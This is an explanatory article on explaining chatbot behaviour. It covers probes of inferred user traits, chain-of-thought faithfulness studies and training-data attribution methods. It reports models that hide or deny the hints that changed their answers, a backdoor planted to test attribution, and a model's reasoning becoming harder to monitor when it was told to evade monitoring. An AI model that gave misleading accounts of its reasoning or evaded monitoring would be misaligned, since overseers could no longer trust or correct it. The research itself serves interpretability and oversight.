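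TalkTuner uses probes, small classifiers that learn to predict traits of the user, such as age, gender and income, from the model's activations. A panel beside the chat shows each estimate with a confidence level. The estimates change during the conversation, and even "Hi, how are you?" can move the age estimate from child to adult.

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. TalkTuner lets users test this with sliders that change the model's internal estimate of who they are. If someone asks for holiday ideas, moves the income slider, and gets different suggestions when they ask again, the model's estimate of their income affects its answers. Wattenberg says that the same system can give "diametrically opposed answers" depending only on who the user is.

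Seven of the 19 students in one study said explicitly that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. Some participants felt validated by the estimates, and others felt watched. One said that if the model was always making such estimates, they would rather see and adjust them. The study was small and measured plausibility, not faithfulness.

The prototype is old by the standards of the field, and later work has been partly about policy. Viégas and Wattenberg took it to a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where participants objected that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. They proposed studying real conversations as well as synthetic ones, giving users access to the traits that models infer about them, and creating incentives for companies to open their models. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has illustrated the stakes with a car dealer's chatbot that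 might accurately estimate how much a buyer is ready to spend. The buyer could not check for this with their own dashboard, because probes need access to the model's activations.

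## What a chatbot's own explanation is worth

The easiest way to find out why a chatbot said something is to ask it. In the kettle shop example, the chatbot would tell the customer that current policy allows 30 days, which is plausible but false. Some kinds of explanation deserve more trust than others, though. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a reason the chatbot gives when a user asks afterwards. Researchers have also begun to train models to report on their own internals, and they check these reports against measurements.

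Even specialists often take written reasoning at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

### Planting a cause

If researchers plant a cause in the prompt, they know what a faithful explanation should mention. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added features that pushed a model towards a particular answer, such as an authority's supposed opinion, and found that these changed the model's answers but went unmentioned in its written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1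 did so 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used a hint but wrote that they saw none.

The largest of these tests is Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers 12 models with public weights. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. It then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, chosen at random. Young counted the hint as a cause only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in about a third of the runs with a written hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The score was

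$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model explained very little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more, and so did the judge. Young also scored the same cases with a search for telltale phrases, backed up by a panel of three models for the unclear ones:

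| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt mark it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
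| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap on the professor hint is wide because the phrase search counts any mention, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor and still present its answer as independent work. Such differences in scoring make the percentages hard to compare between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model may all have contributed. Some of the switches may not be due to the hint, since a model that is almost equally likely to give either of two answers can change its answer from one run to the next.

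By Claude's judgement, the hint about an earlier conversation was acknowledged least often, which is a concern for chatbots with memory. If a stored note records that the kettle chatbot said "30 days" last month, the note could push it towards the same answer without appearing in its reasoning. Helpful hints may also go unmentioned. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

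### Contradictions without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning is also unfaithful on ordinary questions, without artificial planted hints. It used 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, and the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question, explaining that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina. By the same reasoning, the answer to the reversed question is yes, but the model usually answered no to that as well, now arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

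The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one question than on the other, and if the error matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The rates were 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. These rates are far lower than the failure rates with planted hints, but the test catches only one kind of unfaithfulness. The different wordings might also have led the model to retrieve different facts, which would make it inconsistent even if its reasoning wasn't justifying an answer it had already chosen. However, the researchers could partly predict the bias from the model's activations before the reasoning began, which is evidence against that explanation.

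### What an omission shows

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. A few sentences can't list everything that affected a computation spread over billions of weights. If the kettle chatbot writes in its reasoning that "the help page gives 30 days" but leaves out that it favours whichever page comes first, its explanation is true but incomplete. The explanation would be false if the chatbot wrote that current policy allows 30 days.

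They first repeated the usual result on three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the model had been using reasoning that counts as unfaithful under the hint test. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, a hint might lead the model to write an argument for the hinted option, which then leads it to that answer. A reader would see a real step towards the answer but not the hint that prompted it.

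Their other test generated many responses to each question and measured how often at least one in a group of $k$ mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% for groups of 16, though the other two stayed below 50%. For hints in tags or visual marks, more responses made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but it is less reassuring for a user, who normally reads one response. If a share $p$ of responses mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ does is

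$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $k = 16$, this reaches about 90% when $p$ is only 13%.

The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that the original experiment by Turpin and colleagues ruled out only the simple picture in which the question affects the answer entirely through the written reasoning. The experiment didn't establish how much of the effect does go through it. Some researchers also argue that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it isn't fully faithful, because a monitor needs only some sign of trouble. The evidence supports using written reasoning as a source of leads. The shop learns very little if the reasoning doesn't mention last year's help page, but if it does, the shop can remove the page and see whether the answer changes.

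Written reasoning also seems to have become less dependable in at least one leading model of 2026, GPT-6 Astra. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI as finding a "substantial decrease" in how well it can monitor the model's reasoning. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* bases its concern largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

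### Reasons given afterwards

When a user asks "Why did you say that?", the model generates new text from the conversation so far. If the weights and the preceding text are the same, processing the conversation again recreates the internal activity behind the first answer, and the model can in principle use some of that activity to explain the answer. But ordinary training does little to teach a model to do this accurately, because it mostly rewards explanations for being plausible.

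The user may also see less than the model wrote. Using a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because the prompt only asked the models to select an answer, and they could do that in a short reply without mentioning the hint. Still, a user who sees only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

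Questions about the chatbot's training are harder. Training changes the model's weights but doesn't give it a list of the examples or scores that changed them. If the customer asks whether the developer trained the chatbot to give short answers, the chatbot can use its system prompt, general writing about chatbots and perhaps some information about its own tendencies, but it can't look up how graders scored short answers.

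An update adds another difficulty, because the version explaining an answer may not be the one that gave it. Suppose the customer reopens Monday's conversation on Tuesday, after the provider has released new weights, and asks why the chatbot answered "30 days". The new version reads Monday's answer as text in its prompt and processes that text with its own weights. It will probably write "I said 30 days because", although another version gave the answer. If Tuesday's version tends to use the page with the later date, it might describe that tendency correctly and still be wrong about Monday's answer. The provider could help by including in the prompt the version number for each message and a list of what changed between versions. The chatbot could then report this information as it would any other document, and the customer could check it.

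### Which internal contents a model can put into words

Even when the weights stay the same, a model can report only part of what happens inside it. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) tries to identify that part. The researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in a model's activity at layer $\ell$ affects its final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

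$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the patterns that combine a few of these word directions. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), J-space holds a few dozen concepts at once and accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

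In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the list. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the part outside it. Swapping only the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger outside part. What the model can report therefore depends mainly on a small part of its activity.

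Other behaviour can bypass the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then called the language French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They found a similar split with line length. The model broke lines in the right place without any number appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length, the number did appear, and changing it altered the stated length but not where the model broke the line.

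These experiments show that a model can report one thing while its behaviour follows another. The kettle chatbot's preference for the first page could work in this automatic way. If so, its answer to a question about that preference might be only a guess, though nobody has tested a habit like that. The lens is approximate and mostly finds concepts that fit in a single token, so a model may still be able to report a concept missing from the lens's list. Even if a chatbot can put something into words, it may not do so accurately when a user asks.

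### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to report accurately on their own workings. They trained the models on three tasks: describing what activates a feature, predicting the effect of changing some internal activity, and predicting the effect of removing a hint from a question. They got the correct answers from existing interpretability methods or by making the change and observing the result.

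For the hint task, they added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with and without it. The trained model had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. For the task on internal activity, they might take activity from a prompt about Rome, insert it while the model was completing "Paris is the capital of", and see whether the answer changed from France to Italy. A prediction counted as an exact match only if both parts were right:

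| Predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a change to its internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| After the removal of a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The hint changed the answer in roughly half the examples, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Its reports therefore understated the hint's influence, as written reasoning does when it leaves out a hint. Training made the reports much more accurate, and Qwen learned to predict its own behaviour better than Llama did.

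When the researchers trained both Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B to describe Llama-3.1-8B's features, Llama did better, scoring 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions, against 70.3 for Qwen. This suggests that Qwen wasn't simply better at the tasks. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 74.1 at best. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.0 and 77.1, so for this task the advantage seems to come more from having similar internals than from being the same model.

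These reports still aren't quite self-explanations, because the trained model is describing an earlier version of itself. Training changes the weights of the model that does the explaining, so the researchers scored its explanations against a frozen copy of the original. Each update to the chatbot would require new measurements. Retraining might not need many examples, though, since Llama reached 71–89% of its final scores on features with 0.8% of the training data. The hint task used questions with one-letter answers, whereas a chatbot may answer a customer's question about a kettle in several paragraphs. Li and colleagues advise checking such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

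## Tracing a response to training data

The kettle chatbot sometimes answers "30 days" even when neither help page is in its prompt, so part of the explanation must come from its training examples. Training data attribution estimates how a response would have differed if particular training examples had been left out or weighted differently.

### The counterfactual

The standard target is leave-one-out retraining. A researcher removes one example, $z$, trains the model again in the same way, and measures how the loss on the response changes:

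$$\Delta(z) = \ell_q(\Theta_{-z}) - \ell_q(\Theta)$$

Here $q$ is the query (a prompt and the response under study), and $\Theta_{-z}$ are the weights after training without $z$. The loss $\ell_q$ is the negative log-probability of the response. If $\Delta$ is positive, the response is less probable after training without $z$, so $z$ supported it.

Checking a million examples this way takes at least a million training runs. In practice it takes many more, because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data in different orders give slightly different models, and the difference between them can easily be larger than the effect of one example.

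Backup causes are a problem here too. If thousands of shop pages give a 30-day limit, each of them may score near zero.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

Suppose training has reached the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. At a minimum the slope of the loss, or gradient, is zero in every direction. Removing $z$ takes away its share of the slope, $\frac{1}{n}g_z$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. The old weights are then no longer at a minimum, and the weights shift by some small amount $\delta$ until the slope is zero again. How far they shift depends on the curvature $H$, also known as the Hessian, which records how quickly each slope changes as each weight changes. A shift of $\delta$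 changes the slope by about $H\delta$, so

$$H\delta - \tfrac{1}{n}g_z \approx 0, \qquad \delta \approx \tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_z.$$

Multiplying this shift by the query's own gradient, $g_q$, gives the change in the query's loss:

$$\Delta(z) \approx \tfrac{1}{n}\,g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

The factor $1/n$ is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

To illustrate the effect of curvature, suppose a model has two weights, the query's gradient is (1, 2), and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

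| Example | Gradient | Plain product with the query | Influence, with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.5 |
| B | (0, −1) | −2 | −2 |
| C | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 |

The plain product multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so A scores 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and C scores 1 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 4. But the loss curves steeply in the first weight, so the rest of the data strongly constrains it. Removing C would move this weight by only 4/4 = 1, which gives C a score of 1. Removing A would move the first weight by 0.5 and the second by 1. The query is twice as sensitive to the second weight, so A scores 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5. B has a negative score because training on it made the response less likely. It could be a page that gives a 14-day limit.

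Real language models don't satisfy the assumptions. Developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, and in some directions the curvature is zero or negative, so $H$ may have no usable inverse. Damping, the usual remedy, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature of every weight. However, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. In the example, a $\lambda$ of 100 makes the curvatures 104 and 101, and A and C almost tie again.

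The size of $H$ is another obstacle. It has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need $10^{18}$ entries. K-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and represents its curvature with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this reduces about 5.6 trillion entries to 10 million. A refined version, EK-FAC, corrects some of the error but requires another pass over the training data.

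### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run instead of analysing where it ended. In the simplest kind of training, a step on example $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_z$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this lowers the query's loss by $\eta\, g_q^\top g_z$. TracIn adds up these amounts over saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(q,z) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \ell_q(\Theta_t)^\top\, \nabla \ell_z(\Theta_t)$$

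Each term is a plain product like those in the table, so it does not involve curvature. The sum approximates how much the steps on $z$ lowered the query's loss when they were taken, and does not account for how later training changed those gains.

A fuller formula includes the later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study one that estimates the effect of removing $z$ from a single step $s$:

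$$\Delta \approx \eta_s\, g_q^\top \Big[\prod_{t>s}(I - \eta_t H_t)\Big]\, g_z$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and the curvatures from the example, each later step keeps 60% of a change to the first weight and 90% of a change to the second. After five such steps, the products for A and C, which were tied at 4, have fallen to 1.34 and 0.31.

If an example contributes a little at every step of a long run, its surviving contributions to the first weight add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 0.25, which is one divided by the curvature of 4. The influence function therefore gives the same result as following every step, provided that the run is long and the curvature stays constant, but neither assumption is safe for a chatbot.

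### TRAK

TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) makes the influence function practical to compute with two approximations. It treats the log-odds of the model's answer as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. This turns the problem into a form of logistic regression, whose curvature can be calculated from gradients alone. If the rows of a table $G$ are the gradients of the training examples, the curvature is roughly $G^\top G$. For example, two examples with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1) would give the curvatures of 4 and 1 used above.

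TRAK also shortens every gradient by multiplying it by a random table $P$, which might turn a billion numbers into a few thousand. Random projection roughly preserves the products between gradients, so examples that were similar before stay similar. With $\tilde g = P^\top g$ for each shortened gradient, the core of the score is

$$\tilde g_q^\top\,(\tilde G^\top \tilde G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\tilde g_z.$$

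Several later methods share this design, including LoGRA and TrackStar. A developer computes and stores the shortened gradients once and can then score many responses. Longer versions give better scores but take more storage. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the storage by splitting each shortened gradient into two thin factors, and keeps only the main directions of the curvature. These changes let the team apply the approach to Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

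### Different methods answer different questions

These methods often rank the same examples differently, and researchers usually blame approximation error. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a more basic reason is that the methods estimate different counterfactuals. A counterfactual has three parts: the behaviour the researcher measures, the change to the training example, and the training that follows.

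| Method | Usual measure of behaviour | Change to the example | Training that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Any | Removal | A complete new run |
| Influence function | Loss on the response | Slightly more or less weight | A shift to a nearby minimum |
| TracIn | Loss on the response | More weight | Separate steps at saved checkpoints |
| Formula with later steps | Loss on the response | Removal from one step | The rest of the same run |
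| TRAK | Log-odds of the answer | Removal | Refitting a linear version of the model |

To separate this from approximation error, they used an image classifier simple enough for accurate calculations. The ranking based on one training step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking based on the shift to a new minimum. More accurate calculations wouldn't have made the rankings agree, because each was a good measure of a different effect.

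The measure of behaviour matters just as much. In another experiment they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on school science questions and planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces a wrong answer when a trigger appears in a certain context. The backdoor worked on 80.9% of the prompts meant to activate it. Other training examples contained the same trigger in harmless contexts. The researchers then tested which methods ranked the poisoned examples highest, scoring them by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

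| Method | Using the loss on the whole response | Using the raw score of the answer token |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.872 |
| Gradient similarity, final model only | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.193 |
| Random ranking | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The response includes a written rationale, so averaging over all its tokens obscures the one token that the backdoor changes. For finding examples with mismatched rationales, however, the loss on the rationale worked better than the loss on the answer token, so no single measure was best for every task.

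Retraining confirmed the result. Without the top 10% of examples from TracIn's better ranking, the backdoor worked only about 5% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. Someone tracing the kettle answer should probably score only the token "30" rather than the whole polite reply.

### How well the estimates match retraining

The most direct test is to do the retraining whose effect the score is supposed to predict. Li, Le and colleagues did this for GPT2-small, a model with 124 million weights, using only 1,024 training sequences. They picked 50 of the sequences at random, then trained one model on all 1,024 and 50 models that each left out a different one of the 50. They repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out the noise, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

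For each of 487 test passages, they compared the ranking of the 50 sequences by score with the ranking by measured effect. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Some of the shortfall may come from noise that remained in the measured effects after 50 repetitions. Still, a correlation of 0.4 leaves many examples in the wrong order, and the dataset was tiny, which made the check practical.

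A cheaper and more common check is the linear datamodeling score. It compares the summed scores of the examples in a random subset with the behaviour of a model trained on that subset, across many subsets. Li, Le and colleagues used 100 random halves of a larger dataset, with five models for each half:

| Method | Correlation with retraining | Stored gradients or statistics | Time to score 487 passages |
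|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, high-storage setting | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, high-storage setting | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| Plain gradient product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

The curvature term is worth computing here because the plain product is almost useless without it. EK-FAC is the most accurate but has to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of questions.

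The scores seem more dependable at the extremes. For a sample of ten passages, Li, Le and colleagues removed the 1% of training sequences with the highest LoRIF scores and retrained the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a passage, rose by 2.87, whereas it fell by 0.68 when they removed the lowest-scoring 1% instead. An analyst can therefore learn something from the highest-scoring sequences without trusting their exact order.

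Retraining is too expensive for the larger models, so the researchers instead took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples. This made the response more probable, by about 1% for OLMo-3-7B and 0.4% for Apertus-70B. They also had a language model judge the top-ranked example for 1,000 responses from each model, and it rated the example completely irrelevant in 18% of cases for OLMo and 16% for Apertus. An irrelevant example may still have influenced the response, but an analyst would find it hard to use in an explanation.

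Most formulas for methods that follow the training run describe stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training procedure. This has caused avoidable error, because developers usually train language models with AdamW, which carries momentum from step to step and scales the change to each weight separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the measured effect of removing an example from one step.

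| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for the simple procedure | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

These rank correlations are much higher than LoRIF's, but the counterfactual is easier to predict because the example is removed from only one training step and the rest of the run stays the same. Accuracy also falls as the learning rate rises and as more training follows that step, which makes it harder to trace a response to data from early in pre-training.

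### Text matching and the right examples

Searching the training text is much simpler than calculating gradients. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training text of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match part of a response word for word. For the kettle answer, such a search might return pages that contain "within 30 days", including some about library books. It would miss a page that reads "you have a month to send it back", even if training on that page had moved the weights in the same direction. Finding matches also doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without those passages.

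Text matching is nevertheless hard to beat. BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, outperformed gradient methods in fact-tracing tests from 2022 and 2025 but trailed them in a 2026 benchmark. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that these benchmarks differ in documents, questions and tasks simultaneously, so nobody could tell why the results conflicted. They built a benchmark that let them change one property at a time.

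Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so that the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found under 10%, while EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. When irrelevant documents that copied the question's wording were added, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. Keyword search worked well throughout because each invented function had a unique name.

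Much of the failure came from how the methods add up a document's tokens. The usual training loss and the negative log-odds have gradients that point in the same direction but differ in length:

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \ell_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the model has learned a fact so well that $p$ is 0.99, the token that states the fact counts for a hundredth of what it would under the log-odds. The better a document has taught its lesson, the less its key token adds to the score, and the rest of the document drowns it out. In one case the usual loss ranked a correct document 1,499th out of 1,500, and the log-odds ranked it 12th.

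Switching to the log-odds and averaging only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Switching to the log-odds also helped in a retraining test on an older set of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy on those facts by 8% with the usual loss and 40% with the log-odds. Averaging only the highest-scoring tokens made little difference in that test.

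Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test on pre-training, which is closer to how a chatbot acquires most of its habits. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without any sentence that their filters linked to a particular point of grammar or fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered one got wrong, and checked whether the ten most influential training sentences for each question came from the filtered-out set. To isolate the point being tested, they scored how much more a training sentence influenced the right version of a test sentence than the wrong version, such as "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself".

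The share of correct sentences in the top ten depended heavily on the property. The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". It reached 51% for words that need a negative, like "anymore", and for one kind of question, but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the share was at most 35% in a general collection and 26% in Wikipedia.

Keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best gradient method on the questions and did worse on everything else. The word that differs between the twins explains much of this. The two sentences about the boy differ only in "himself", and searching for that word finds sentences with exactly the right grammar. When the twins are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the search is for "France", which returns every sentence about France, whether or not it mentions Paris.

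Most of the influential sentences outside the expected set were still related to the grammar in question. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. An analyst looking for a page that states a fact about Paris will often find one that only mentions Paris, which doesn't necessarily mean the method is wrong. An attempt to filter out every sentence that stated the facts removed only 52 of the roughly 113 that the model had learned from the general collection. The filters may have missed some sentences, but names that often appear in similar contexts can also lead a model to the right answer.

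It therefore helps to ask a contrastive question about a chatbot's reply. "Why 30 days and not 14?" gives the method a nearly identical reply to subtract, whereas "Why this reply?" also brings up examples of politeness and grammar. For reflexives and words like "anymore", the scores identified the right sentences only when the method had a nearly identical sentence to subtract.

### Tracing a circuit to the examples that formed it

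The same mathematics can start from a component inside the model instead of from a response. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replace the loss on the query with a measure $f$ of how well a component does its job, and count only that component's own weights, $\Theta_{\text{sub}}$:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\Theta_{\text{sub}}}\ell_z^\top\; H_{\text{sub}}^{-1}\; \nabla_{\Theta_{\text{sub}}} f$$

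They applied this mainly to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more probable. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, the researchers scored all the training data from the period when these heads form. When they reran that part of training, removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect.

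A person would often not have picked the influential examples. Many were highly repetitive text, such as XML and LaTeX code, and one was a meaningless string of the same four letters repeated. The models' ability to learn from patterns in a prompt rose and fell with the heads, which supports the long-standing theory that the heads are partly responsible for it.

However, the models trained with and without the influential examples eventually reached similar scores. The heads made some progress even when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the examples. The influential examples therefore changed how quickly the heads formed, but probably not whether they formed. Saying that certain examples "created" a circuit can give the false impression that the circuit depended on them, even if they did affect when it formed.

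Chen, Luo and Pan also scored examples for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights but did not have the resources to retrain them, so the causal evidence comes only from very small models. Someone would have to find the component responsible for the kettle chatbot's preference for the first help page before applying the method to that preference.

### Models built to reveal their sources

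A developer can also prepare for the question during training. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, give each training dataset a tag and show the model every example in two forms. One is the ordinary prompt and response. In the other, a special debug marker comes before the prompt and the dataset's tag comes after the response. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{debug}},$$

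where $\beta$ sets the importance of the second form. Users get normal responses, and a developer who adds the marker gets the response and a tag.

The researchers tested this on two models with 8 billion weights each, using four datasets for instruction tuning and a fifth for reinforcement learning. On new questions from the same five sources, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with a billion weights, trained to recognise the datasets, was right about 98% of the time.

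That comparison makes the result hard to interpret as causal tracing. The classifier has no information about how the chatbot produced its response, so it can score highly just because the datasets are easy to tell apart. It will give a medical question the medical dataset's tag even if the model could have answered just as well before training on that dataset. Testing whether the tags identify causes would require removing a dataset, retraining, and checking whether the responses with its tag changed. A tag also covers a whole dataset, which is enough for a developer deciding what to audit but doesn't identify a particular page about returns.

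Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, build the tracing into the architecture, so the model doesn't have to name anything. Just before their model, PRISM, predicts a token, it rebuilds its final internal state from a few of its prototypes. Prototypes are learned vectors that training keeps close to groups of similar passages in the data. The scores for all possible next tokens are then a sum:

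$$\text{scores} = W r + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is its strength, $W$ converts internal states into token scores, and $r$ is the part the prototypes don't capture. An analyst can read how much each prototype added to the score for "30" and look up the passages near that prototype. Suppressing a prototype shows whether the prediction depended on it.

The sum is exact, but passages are linked to a prototype by similarity, and a passage can resemble a prototype without having shaped it. Ley and colleagues therefore also calculate influence functions over the prototypes, which they report is about 500 times faster than standard methods that use the same memory. Their models have up to 1.6 billion weights and come within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary models on average accuracy. Prototypes can be added to an existing model, but they are clearest in a model trained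 with them from the start, so PRISM is better suited to explaining future chatbots than current ones.

### Many training stages and closed data

Influence functions assume that training minimised one loss on one dataset. Each stage of a chatbot's training has its own data and objective, so the final weights do not minimise the pre-training loss or most of the others. Mo and colleagues mention unstable scores across stages as a reason for using tags. An analyst can score one stage's examples with the checkpoint from the end of that stage, but this leaves out how later stages strengthened or erased what the model had learned. Following an example's effect through the later steps would require the complete record of the run, and the errors that Deng and colleagues measured grow with every step. In reinforcement learning, the model also trains on text it generated, which a search of the original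 data cannot find.

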